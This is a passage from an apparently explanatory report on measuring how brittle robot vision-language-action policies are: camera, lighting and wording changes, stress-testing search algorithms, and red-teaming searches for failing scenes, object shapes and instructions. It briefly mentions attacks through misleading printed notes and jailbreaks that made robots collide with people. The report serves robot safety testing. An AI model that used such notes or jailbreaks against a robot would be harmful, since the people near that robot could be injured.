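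Limits on movement cannot prevent every harm, because a robot can pour detergent into a coffee machine slowly and gently. The owner can also keep chemicals and knives out of the robot's reach, and the manufacturer can require someone to press a physical button before the robot turns on a cooker. The button requirement also prevents harmless cooking when nobody is home, so it makes sense only for the few actions that could cause serious injury.

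### From demonstrations to products on sale

Burbano and colleagues, VicOne and the Binghamton team all attacked systems they had assembled or trained themselves. A product may use a different model, cover text in its pictures or check its plans. In the sorting experiment, changing only the model varied the success rate of the same notes between 5% and 29%. Patel stresses that adding the Binghamton trigger to a request would not make an ordinary robot dangerous.

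According to Ravichandran and colleagues, earlier research used jailbreaks to make robots, even commercial ones, behave dangerously, such as by colliding with people. There is less evidence for attacks through printed notes, but they need no special equipment, and a home is full of text that nobody has checked, from cereal boxes to post.

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the newest, but newer models are not necessarily safer. Chang and colleagues found that models with better perception responded more to both helpful and misleading text. A robot may also keep its original model for years. Manufacturers can test how vulnerable their finished robot is by placing misleading and helpful notes around it, with its final software installed and its arm moving, and counting how often it acts on them.

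## How much small changes degrade learned robot policies

A learned policy can fail without any attacker, for example because the camera has slipped a few degrees or the cup is further left than usual. To measure this, testers pick a task that the policy has mastered, change only one thing about the scene, and compare the success rates before and after. The drop in success rate equals the rise in failure rate used earlier to define brittleness. Testers need a mastered task because a policy that succeeds only 10% of the time can lose at most 10 percentage points and would look robust.

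### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on ten VLAs with 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The table gives success rates in percent for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more precise version of the open model OpenVLA. The last column gives the average drop in success rate across all ten models, in percentage points.

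| Factor | What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1 | 94.2 | |
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, 15–75° around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | 59.7 | 15.8 | 62 |
| Starting pose | Arm's joint angles, by a combined 0.1–0.5 radians (about 6–29°) | 37.2 | 6.6 | 60 |
| Image noise | Blur, fog, view through uneven glass | 76.7 | 79.4 | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or target object moved | 77.1 | 70.4 | 30 |
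| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8 | 79.6 | 30 |
| Wording | Instruction rewritten | 81.5 | 61.0 | 25 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 92.4 | 78.5 | 23 |

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand, so its view stays familiar when someone shifts the main camera. Under camera changes, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of runs, and the version without one succeeded in 16.8%.

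Fei and colleagues then released 10,030 altered scenes. These are harder than a random sample because the team removed scenes that all or most of the models had solved. Models therefore fail more often on the released set than they would on random changes of the same kind.

### Robust to wording, or ignoring it

Rewording the instructions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance surprisingly little, even when "plate" became "the flat surface used for holding food". To find out why, Fei and colleagues gave the model no instruction at all. Its success hardly changed on tasks with a single object to fetch, and fell sharply only on the longest tasks.

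They also changed the target, for example by asking for the butter in a scene where the robot had learned to fetch the soup. Success fell to almost zero, and the robot usually still fetched the soup. New wording had done little harm because the words mostly didn't affect what the robot did. A home robot with this fault might bring a pot of hot tea to someone who asked for an empty cup.

Training data may explain this. If the soup scene always comes with the soup instruction, the model can learn the task from the picture alone. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) used a part of LIBERO where ten tasks share one scene, so the picture does not reveal which task to do. When they swapped the instructions, every model they tested completed the new task in 76% to 99% of runs and never did the original one.

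Those tasks were all from the training set, however. *LIBERO-Pro*, a related benchmark, includes new tasks in familiar scenes. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 0.75% of these new tasks, but in about 96% when only the wording changed.

Fei and colleagues also found that success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every camera, so the models do need camera images. With only the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs using the wrist camera. This helps explain why some models cope well with changes in lighting, which affect the wrist camera's close-up view less.

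### Two changes at once

In a real home, the camera may have slipped on the same day that the owner bought a new tablecloth. If the two changes caused failures independently, we could multiply the success rates. Fei and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 runs for each combination:

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Product | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 57.3% | 85.8% | 49.1% | 37.7% |
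| Noise and background | 71.5% | 85.8% | 61.3% | 51.1% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

All 15 pairs did worse than the product, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin. A plausible reason is that a model can make up for one poor source of information with another. If the main camera has moved, the wrist camera can still guide the hand, unless its picture is blurred. Testing one factor at a time therefore overestimates how well the model will work in a home where several things have changed.

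### How newer models do

Many developers now test their models on LIBERO-Plus. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) report results for their own model, w²VLA, and for π0.5 in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. The table also includes models from *Leap-VLA* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026) and *E0.5* (2026). All figures are percentage success rates on the released set of scenes.

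| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Light | All seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, as tested in 2025 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 53.6 |
| w²VLA | 9.8 | 59.9 | 87.0 | 69.7 |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 69.2 |
| π0.5 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 84.6 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| E0.5 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 98.5 | 88.8 |

The best models have improved a great deal, but a model with a good overall score can still have a severe weakness. w²VLA and Leap-VLA have almost the same overall score, yet w²VLA nearly always fails when the camera moves, while Leap-VLA does poorly under new lighting. w²VLA lost half a point under image noise. It lost nothing when the instruction was reworded, because another program first turns every wording of an instruction into the same short command.

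Success under normal conditions is also a poor predictor of robustness. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six current models and found that the most robust one ranked below several others on the unchanged tasks. On average, the six models succeeded in 58% of runs with camera changes and 60% of runs with changes to the robot.

A fault in LIBERO-Plus distorted some scores. Ide and colleagues found that 84.7% of its instructions end in stray technical text, such as a string of camera settings. Removing this text raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA by 18 to 52 percentage points. The other eight models they tested, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, changed by at most 8.2 points, so the fault cannot explain π0's collapse under camera changes. Even adding two neutral words to an ordinary instruction lowered the success rate of one version of SmolVLA by 76 points.

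### Why policies are so brittle

One cause is that the training demonstrations barely vary. In six of LIBERO's ten object-fetching tasks, the target is in the same place in all 50 official starting scenes, within 0.7 millimetres of where it was in the demonstrations. A policy can therefore score well by memorising where to reach.

On the standard test, X-VLA, another recent model, succeeded 97.8% of the time, about as often as π0.5 (98.2%). When Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres, X-VLA's success rate fell to 22.1%, while π0.5's fell only to 89.5%.

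Extra training can make a policy more sensitive to small changes. After further training on one task, π0.5 still succeeded every time with the target in its usual place, but its success rate when the target was moved fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. A manufacturer that tunes a robot for one customer's kitchen could make it more brittle without noticing.

Camera changes do so much harm because a policy has to convert positions in the picture into movements of the arm. Tsagkas and colleagues gave w²VLA the exact location of each object in the picture, but it still failed when the camera moved because it had learned a conversion that was correct only for the original camera position.

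A simple calculation shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a camera points straight at a cup one metre away and then turns by an angle α. In the picture, the cup shifts as if it had moved sideways by

100 cm × tan α

A policy that still uses the old conversion reaches 1.7 centimetres to the side of the cup at one degree, 3.5 at two and 5.2 at three. If the gripper can tolerate an error of 3 centimetres, the robot succeeds at one degree and fails at two. This could produce a curve like that of the imaginary robot A, which did well at one degree and badly at three. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar on a real arm. With the camera in a new place, the hand got close to the object but failed to grasp it precisely.

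Small errors also build up during a rollout, especially if the robot rarely takes a new picture of the scene. By default, π0.5 carries out 50 movements between pictures, which takes 2.5 seconds in LIBERO. In Ide and colleagues' runs with the target moved, it succeeded 40.2% of the time with this setting and 89.5% of the time when it took a new picture every 10 movements. But more frequent pictures do not help every model. X-VLA's success rate on long tasks fell from 91.0% to 58.2% when it carried out 5 movements between pictures instead of 30.

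Long tasks give errors more chances to cause a failure. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot completes the whole task in about 90% of attempts. If a moved camera lowers each step's success rate to 90%, the robot completes the task in about 35% of attempts. In Heo and colleagues' simulations, going from a small camera shift to a large one reduced π0.5's success rate from 97.6% to 68.8% on object-fetching tasks and from 85.6% to 14.6% on long tasks.

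### Training for a camera that moves

Training on more varied data can reduce this degradation. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but under changes of starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Starting pose was the only one of the seven factors that they had not varied in the new data. The training camera angles also differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees. The improvement is therefore good evidence that policies can learn to handle the kinds of changes they were trained on, but weak evidence that they will handle others.

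Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, showed π0.5 pairs of pictures of the same moment from two camera positions. The correct movement is the same for both, so they penalised the model for predicting different ones. In simplified form:

training error = error in copying the demonstration + 0.1 × (difference between the two predictions)²

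On the camera part of LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded in 16.8% of runs after training with a fixed camera, 79.8% after training on the pairs without the penalty, and 87.2% after training on the pairs with the penalty. Most of the gain therefore came from the varied pictures. The researchers blacked out the wrist camera throughout, so these figures are not comparable with those in the tables above. On a real robot with a camera position not used in training, the method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%, with ten runs for each task and camera position.

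Another approach corrects the camera image instead of changing the policy. Heo and colleagues used a separate model to redraw each image as it would look from the original camera position. With large shifts of the main camera, this raised π0.5's success rate from 45.0% to 92.5%. The correction adds about 30 milliseconds of delay and requires the camera's current position, so it will be wrong if someone knocks the camera and nobody notices. Heo and colleagues also found that shifting a wrist camera by 3 centimetres can halve the success rate.

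### Tests on real robots

Physical tests are slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task, too few to rule out frequent failures.

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on a Franka arm, a common research robot. The arm attempted five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl, while the researchers rotated the camera around the robot's base. They also tested their own method, CamVLA, which estimates the camera's position from the picture. Each success rate in the table comes from 300 trials.

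| Model | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

When the camera was moved by 15 degrees, π0's success rate fell by 47 percentage points and GR00T's by 50. CamVLA raised both models' success rates at every angle, but most of that gain was already present before the camera moved. The drop at 15 degrees hardly changed with CamVLA, at 50 points for π0 and 48 for GR00T.

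*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in many more places. In September and October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and offices and university buildings in Singapore. In each comparison, two systems attempted the same task on the same robot, and the operator did not know which system was which. The eight systems were five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

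None of the systems had trained on the tasks they attempted, and none succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task, such as opening and closing things or handling cloth. On tasks that the operators rated as fairly easy, 30.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.4% on the hardest.

The VLAs did much better after training on 100 demonstrations of each task. On the Franka arm, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of 125 trials. But the researchers had recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so this figure doesn't measure how well the policy would work in another flat. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, no VLA completed any of the five tasks, even after training. The operators stopped two tests on a two-armed robot early for safety reasons, one after a single trial.

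The low scores without task training show that high scores in LIBERO are a poor guide to how a robot will perform in an unfamiliar home. The low scores alone do not measure brittleness, because both the task and the surroundings were new.

### Are the tests fair?

Some of the changes in LIBERO-Plus are large, such as moving the camera 75 degrees around the table or adding thick fog, and few households will encounter them. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence of brittleness in everyday use, since their largest rotation was 15 degrees. Comparisons between factors are also uncertain. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 66% success under camera changes and 95% under new lighting for its own model, but notes that the categories differ in difficulty.

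A more serious objection is that a change may make the task impossible. If the cup is out of the camera's view or the arm's reach, we learn nothing about the policy from a failure. Ide and colleagues addressed this by first having another model attempt each task with the object in its new position. They kept only the 27 of 50 combinations of task and position in which that model succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA's 22.1% comes from these combinations, so the tasks were clearly possible.

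E0.5 was trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks, yet it solved 84% of the LIBERO-Plus scenes with a changed camera. At most 16% of these scenes can therefore be impossible to solve, which is far too few to explain why w²VLA failed in 90% of them.

A more important limitation for safety is that these tests record whether the robot finished its task, not whether it moved safely. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore examines successful runs for worse behaviour that the success rate may hide. A robot that delivers a cup after brushing against someone's face, for example, could count as a success. Some failures are also dangerous in themselves. When Fei and colleagues added an object to the table in one simulated scene, the arm hit it instead of turning to avoid it. A robot in a home could hit somebody's hand in the same way.

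## Searching automatically for conditions that cause failure

LIBERO-Plus tests changes that researchers chose in advance, so it can miss a dangerous combination that nobody thought of. A search program instead uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. The simplest goal for such a program is falsification, which means finding a single violation of a written requirement.

### Turning a requirement into a score

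A pass-or-fail result gives a search program little to work with, because a run that almost ended in a collision counts the same as one with nobody nearby. Engineers therefore calculate how close each run came to breaking the requirement. Suppose the example robot must stop its arm before the owner's hand comes within 0.3 metres of the gripper. The score, usually written ρ (rho), is

ρ = minimum of (distance to the owner's hand − 0.3 m), over all moments when the arm is moving.

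A score ρ of 0.5 means the robot met the safety requirement by a margin of half a metre, and a negative score means it broke the requirement. The program searches for environment parameters that make ρ negative.

Corso and colleagues describe how engineers derive such scores from temporal logic, a notation for requirements about time. If a condition must always hold, its score comes from the worst moment of the run. If something only has to happen at some point, such as the owner taking the cup within 60 seconds, the score comes from the best moment. When several requirements apply, the overall score is the lowest individual score.

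Engineers have to put the requirements on a common scale first. A margin of 0.1 metres looks smaller than a margin of 5 newtons, although 5 newtons is much closer to the 140-newton limit for a hand. Dividing each margin by its limit solves this:

ρ = the lower of (distance − 0.3 m) ÷ 0.3 m and (140 N − force) ÷ 140 N

### A search by hand

Suppose the robot's gripper moves towards the owner at 0.5 metres per second. When it is 1.1 metres from the owner's hand, the owner starts to reach for the cup at h metres per second. The robot detects this after d seconds and then needs another 0.2 seconds and 5 centimetres to stop. Using only the distance requirement, the score is

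ρ = 1.1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.5d − h(d + 0.2) = 0.75 − 0.5d − h(d + 0.2)

Nobody has such a formula for a real robot, so the program has to run a simulation to get each score. In this search, h can be up to 1.5 metres per second and d up to 0.3 seconds. The program changes one parameter at a time and keeps the change if the score falls.

| Test | Hand speed h | Delay d | Score ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
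| 1 | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.55 m | Start here |
| 2 | 1.0 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.40 m | Keep |
| 3 | 1.0 m/s | 0 s | 0.55 m | Undo |
| 4 | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.25 m | Keep |
| 5 | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.05 m | Keep |
| 6 | 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | −0.15 m | Failure found |

In test 6, the arm was still moving when the hand was 15 centimetres away. If the tests had reported only pass or fail, the first five would all have been passes, and nothing in their results would have directed the search toward faster hands or longer delays.

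Only 2.6% of the combinations of h and d break the requirement. A tester who picked 20 combinations at random would have a 59% chance of finding no failures. Additional parameters can make the failure region much smaller. If the robot failed only when the light was also in the darkest tenth of its range and the cup's weight in the heaviest tenth, about one random test in 3,800 would find the failure.

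The search by hand worked because every step towards the failure lowered the score. If the robot slowed down whenever it detected a fast hand, the score might rise before it fell, and the program would turn back too early. *Simulated annealing*, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues describe, deals with this by sometimes keeping a worse result:

probability of keeping it = e^(−β × rise in score)

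With β set to 10 per metre, the program has a 37% chance of keeping a change that raises the score by 0.1 metres. Engineers usually increase β during the search, so the program explores widely at first and later concentrates on the best region it has found.

### Random tests and fuzzing

Random testing is easy to set up because it needs only a range for each parameter. The program draws a value from every range, runs the robot and records the result. This method requires no assumptions about where failures are, but most tests find no failure when failures are rare.

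*Fuzz testing* comes from ordinary software, where a program alters valid inputs at random and watches for crashes. In *coverage-guided* fuzzing, the program keeps any altered input that produces new behaviour and alters it further. For a robot arm, new behaviour might mean reaching a part of the table where the arm has never been. The output is a varied collection of tests, including any that caused failures. The weakness is that new behaviour may be safe.

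*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much varying the test scenes helps, by itself, to find failures. In a simulator, four VLAs had to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge. One search placed the objects at random, and another always chose the scene least like those already tested. The second search found hardly any more failures than the first.

### Learning from earlier results

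Kanwal and colleagues then added a small model that predicts failures. After each test, the program trains this model on all the results so far. It generates a set of random scenes, sorts them by how much they differ from earlier tests, and runs the most unusual one that the model expects to fail. Another version combines the two considerations in a single number:

priority = α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × difference from earlier tests

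The weight α starts near zero and rises to 0.85, so the program relies more on its predictions as it collects results. The researchers repeated each 200-test search ten times. The last column shows the best version for each VLA.

| Share of tests that failed | Random | Most unusual scene | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
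| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

For GR00T, this means about 131 failures instead of 71 for the same number of tests. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so a clever search could find few additional failures. The paper describes GR00T's result as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, which is misleading because the policy was the same in both searches and the second search chose harder scenes. None of these figures estimates how often the robot would fail in a home.

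A common alternative is CMA-ES, an optimiser that needs only the scores. It draws a batch of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution around a starting scene, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the scenes with the worst scores. This produces increasingly difficult scenes, but they tend to resemble each other.

Optimisers struggle when conditions change during a run, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a person can move in any of five directions at each of 20 moments, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences. Corso and colleagues call this growth the biggest drawback of methods that optimise the whole sequence at once.

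### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* builds the sequence one step at a time and looks for the most likely failure. It needs a simulator and a probability for each disturbance, such as the camera missing a person for a tenth of a second. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the loop. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, chooses a disturbance. The simulator moves forward one step, then reports how likely the disturbance was and whether the system failed. In simplified form, the total reward for a run is

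reward = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ − penalty if the run ends without a failure

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the disturbances. Suppose the example robot hits the owner if its camera misses a person three times in a row, with a probability of 5% each time. It also hits the owner if a cable slips, which has a probability of 0.1%. The camera sequence has a probability of 0.0125% and a reward of about −9.0, and the cable a reward of −6.9. The program therefore prefers the cable, which is eight times as likely. The penalty can depend on how narrowly the run avoided a failure, so that near misses also guide the search.

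The best-known use is in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. The search found several kinds of near collision. The researchers reported these to the developers, and the results became part of the case for certifying the system. They also used a version of the search to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. Before an update, a robot manufacturer could likewise search for conditions in which the new policy fails and the old one succeeds.

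For self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those a tree search discovered, and needed less computation. But reinforcement learning can require many runs and careful tuning. The result also depends on the probabilities that engineers supply, and nobody has good figures for some of these, such as how often a cable slips in a home.

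### Predicting which scene changes are risky

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to reduce the number of expensive rollouts. Testers first run the policy under selected changes, such as a black table or green light, and label each result as a success or failure. A neural network then represents these scenes as points in an abstract space, placing scenes with the same outcome close together. The search program moves through this space and earns rewards for reaching failures, without running the robot again. It then ranks the changes by how likely they are to cause failure.

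The team tested RoboMD mainly in simulation, on several kinds of policy that lift, stack and thread objects. In one comparison, each method had to identify the riskier scene in 500 pairs, each with one success and one failure. RoboMD was right in about 81% of cases on average, while the best general-purpose vision-language model was right in 54%, little better than guessing. RoboMD's accuracy on changes it had not encountered was between 61% and 80%. On a real UR5e arm, it correctly ranked four objects by risk, including a piece of bread that was new to it, but a random ordering would be right one time in 24.

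RoboMD found between one and six failure modes in each of nine policies, with the fewest in π0. When the researchers retrained a lifting policy on the failures RoboMD had ranked highest, its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on all known failures gave 85.5% accuracy and used 9.0 gigabytes of data, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for the selected failures. This is good evidence that choosing failures carefully can save training data. RoboMD is less suited to finding completely unexpected failures, because it assesses every imagined scene by the nearest one that testers have already labelled.

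### Reshaping objects

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes that a robot cannot handle. *Red teaming* means looking for weaknesses as an opponent would. The program starts with a three-dimensional model of an object that the policy handles well. A person or a vision-language model selects a few points on its surface to move and others to hold still. The program makes new shapes by shifting the movable points and bending the surface smoothly between them, then has the policy attempt the task with each shape in a simulator. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, changes some of their points again and repeats this for about ten rounds.

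The researchers tested policies that grasp household objects, insert a plug and open drawers. For 22 objects, the search reduced grasping success by an average of 76% relative to the original shape. Random changes to the same kinds of points reduced it by 65%, so most of the drop did not require a targeted search. With a limit on how far the points could move, the search still reduced success by 58%.

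The failures also occurred on real robots. The team printed two altered USB plugs and tried each 40 times. Success fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% with one altered plug and 55% with the other. In 20 attempts per shape, altering a mustard bottle reduced grasping success from 80% to 30%, and altering a screwdriver reduced it from 90% to 35%.

The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the insertion policy on each altered plug, using only simulation. On the real arm, success rose to 90% and 82.5%, which also shows that the altered plugs could be inserted. But each copy was tested on the shape it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence that it would handle other unusual plugs. The paper says that performance on the original plug was preserved, but in simulation one copy's success rate on that plug fell from 96% to 87.5%.

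### Collecting many different failures

A developer who wants to repair a policy needs examples of all its failure modes, and an ordinary optimiser may keep returning to one. *Quality-diversity search* keeps the worst failure it finds in each of many categories. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, call their version Q-DEG. It repeats five steps:

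1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes. Each consists of 25 numbers for the positions of the objects, camera and light, and for colours.
2. A repair program makes the smallest change that keeps the task meaningful. If the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl must still be next to the plate.
3. The policy attempts each scene four times in the simulator.
4. The program reads the policy's internal activity at the start of each attempt and condenses it into two coordinates on a grid of 10,000 cells. Scenes that the policy processes in a similar way land in the same or neighbouring cells.
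5. CMA-ES receives credit for a failure rate above the level already typical of that cell, so it gains more from a new kind of failure than from repeating an old one.

Zhao and colleagues tested three VLAs on ten LIBERO tasks, with 3,200 rollouts per search. They compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES alone and with random changes close to the normal scene. All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which the policy sometimes failed. For the two weaker policies, CMA-ES found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes were more alike than Q-DEG's. For π0.5, the strongest policy, Q-DEG found the most.

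The number of scenes somewhat overstates the policies' weaknesses, because a scene counted if a policy failed at least once in four attempts. If a policy failed 3% of the time in every scene, about 11% of scenes would count by chance.

The researchers retrained each policy on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes, plus a tenth of its original training data. They kept a fifth of the scenes for testing. The last column of the table is a new calculation from their results. It shows what share of a robot's tasks would have to be as hard as the Q-DEG scenes, with the rest normal, for retraining to reduce the total number of failures.

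| Policy | Success in normal scenes | Success in Q-DEG scenes | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% → 89.6% | 54.8% → 56.1% | 85% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% → 93.8% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% → 95.6% | 38.0% → 81.8% | 6% |

Retraining π0-FAST this way would therefore make little sense for most homes, but π0.5 could benefit if its surroundings vary a lot. Training on Q-DEG's scenes was not always best either. In scenes found by CMA-ES alone, π0.5 succeeded 58% of the time after training on Q-DEG's scenes and 69% after training on other CMA-ES scenes.

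Zhao and colleagues also retrained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real Kinova arm, which had to move its gripper around the rim of a bowl. In 20 trials per task, the Q-DEG version reached the right bowl more consistently than the other versions, which often went to the same wrong place.

### Searching for instructions that fail

The same methods can find instructions that cause failure. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model receives a picture of the scene and a short description of the task, and writes about ten instructions. The robot tries them in a simulator, and those it fails to carry out become examples for the next round. On instructions found this way, the success rate of 3D-Diffuser, a policy that came before most of today's VLAs, fell from 90% to 53% on one set of tasks and from 79% to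 3% on another. It could follow "Open the drawer", for example, but failed when asked to grip the handle gently and pull.

Newer policies are vulnerable too. Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, searched for difficult instructions for π0 and OpenVLA and found ones that lowered average success from 93.3% to 5.9%. In LIBERO-Plus, ordinary rewording lowered the success of ten VLAs by an average of only 25 percentage points. A policy can therefore handle most wordings and still fail on many others.

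Q-DIG, from Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, collects difficult instructions in eight styles, such as slang, rare words and step-by-step directions. It scores each one by

p × (1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate.

Q-DIG scores an instruction highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and gives it zero when the robot always fails. The search therefore avoids instructions so strange that they no longer describe the task. In LIBERO, Q-DIG found instructions in an average of 97% of the instruction styles, compared with 33% for Embodied Red Teaming. Forty people also ranked Q-DIG's instructions as the most natural.

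Retraining on these instructions raised GR00T N1.6's average success rate from 33.9% to 49.4%, but lowered its success rate on the original instructions from 77.0% to 64.8%. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 76.9% to 82.1%, but it reached 87.3% when retrained on instructions from Embodied Red Teaming, so more varied failures do not always make better training data.

The researchers found the wordings of the instruction in simulation, then tried them on a real arm that had to push a drink can. Before retraining, four of the wordings succeeded 4, 7, 4 and 10 times out of ten in the simulator and 0, 8, 5 and 10 times on the real arm, so the simulator was a useful guide to which wordings were risky. On the real arm, one difficult wording worked in none of ten attempts before retraining and in seven of ten afterwards.

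### Impossible scenes and repeated failures

A search rewarded for causing failures may put the cup out of the arm's reach. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they sampled parameters evenly from their full ranges. After 3,200 rollouts, they had no scenes in which π0-FAST sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and only 29 such scenes for OpenVLA-OFT, because the policies failed every time in most scenes.

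Q-DEG repairs some of these scenes and gives a score of zero to any in which all four attempts fail. This makes sense for retraining, which needs successful attempts to copy, but in a safety test it could hide the worst problems. If a task is possible but the policy fails 90% of the time, all four attempts will fail in 66% of cases. Safety testers can instead check the scene with a second policy, as Ide and colleagues did, or with a human operator, and discard it only if that policy or operator also fails.

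A long list of failures is less useful when many of them are repeats. If 95 of 100 failures involve the same badly placed lamp, the developer learns about only one failure mode from those 95. Tong and colleagues explain that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce repeats, because repeating a successful attack is the safest way to earn a reward. Categories help, but somebody has to choose them. Q-DIG's eight styles do not include spelling mistakes, for example, so the search isn't set up to collect them.

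### Scores that ignore harm

Like the LIBERO-Plus tests, most of these searches record only whether the robot finished its task, so a robot that fails by leaving a cup on the table gets the same score as one that fails by pouring hot tea on someone.

Some researchers measure more than whether a system succeeds. Wu's *SABER* searches for small changes to instructions and also records how often a robot breaks constraints on its behaviour. Across six VLAs, the changes increased violations by 33% and made the robots take 55% more steps. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a reward that rises with both the severity and the likelihood of a failure.

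For robots near people, testers could use the contact limits from the earlier calculations:

ρ = permitted contact speed − actual speed at contact

The speed limit for the KUKA arm in a brief impact with a person's chest is 0.58 metres per second. A blow at 0.80 metres per second would score 0.58 − 0.80 = −0.22, even if the robot then delivered the cup. A score like this requires a simulator that includes people, and its usefulness depends on how realistically they move.

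### The cost of rollouts

If each rollout took one minute, including putting the objects back, Q-DIG's 3,200 rollouts would take 53 hours on a single real robot, and some could damage it. Researchers therefore search mostly in simulators, where many copies of the robot can run at once. Even there, Srikanth and colleagues could run only 3 to 12 rounds of Q-DIG because large VLAs are slow.

Testers can save time by stopping a run as soon as the robot breaks the requirement, or by using a model that needs little computing power to choose the tests, as Kanwal and colleagues did. A sensible compromise is to search in simulation, then repeat the worst failure from each category on the real robot, with a dummy in place of the person. This confirms which of those failures are real but cannot reveal failures that the simulator doesn't model, such as a gripper slipping on a wet cup.

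### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the conditions it varied and the requirement it checked. If the program changed the light and the camera position but never the wording of the instructions, the result doesn't show how the robot responds to unusual instructions. Likewise, a search that checks only for collisions will not detect that the robot left a knife within a child's reach.

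Even within the chosen ranges, testers can cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Testing every combination of just two values for each of Q-DEG's 25 parameters would take more than 33 million scenes. Corso and colleagues describe measures of coverage, such as the size of the largest gap between tests, but a failure region smaller than that gap can still go unnoticed, and ruling out all such regions requires a mathematical proof.

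Testers cannot calculate a failure rate directly from the number of searches that find no failure. The search program deliberately chooses unusual conditions, so its tests do not reflect how often those conditions occur in homes. To estimate the rate, testers need either random tests in which conditions occur as often as they do in homes or a correction for the program's choices.

When a search finds no failures, testers can check how much that result means by planting a fault in a copy of the software and running the same search on it. For example, they could add 0.2 seconds of detection delay whenever the room is dim. If the search finds the planted fault in nine out of ten attempts but finds nothing in the original software, that is good evidence that the original has no similar fault. If it finds the planted fault only once in ten attempts, the testers need a better search or more rollouts.

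## Testing robots against simulated people

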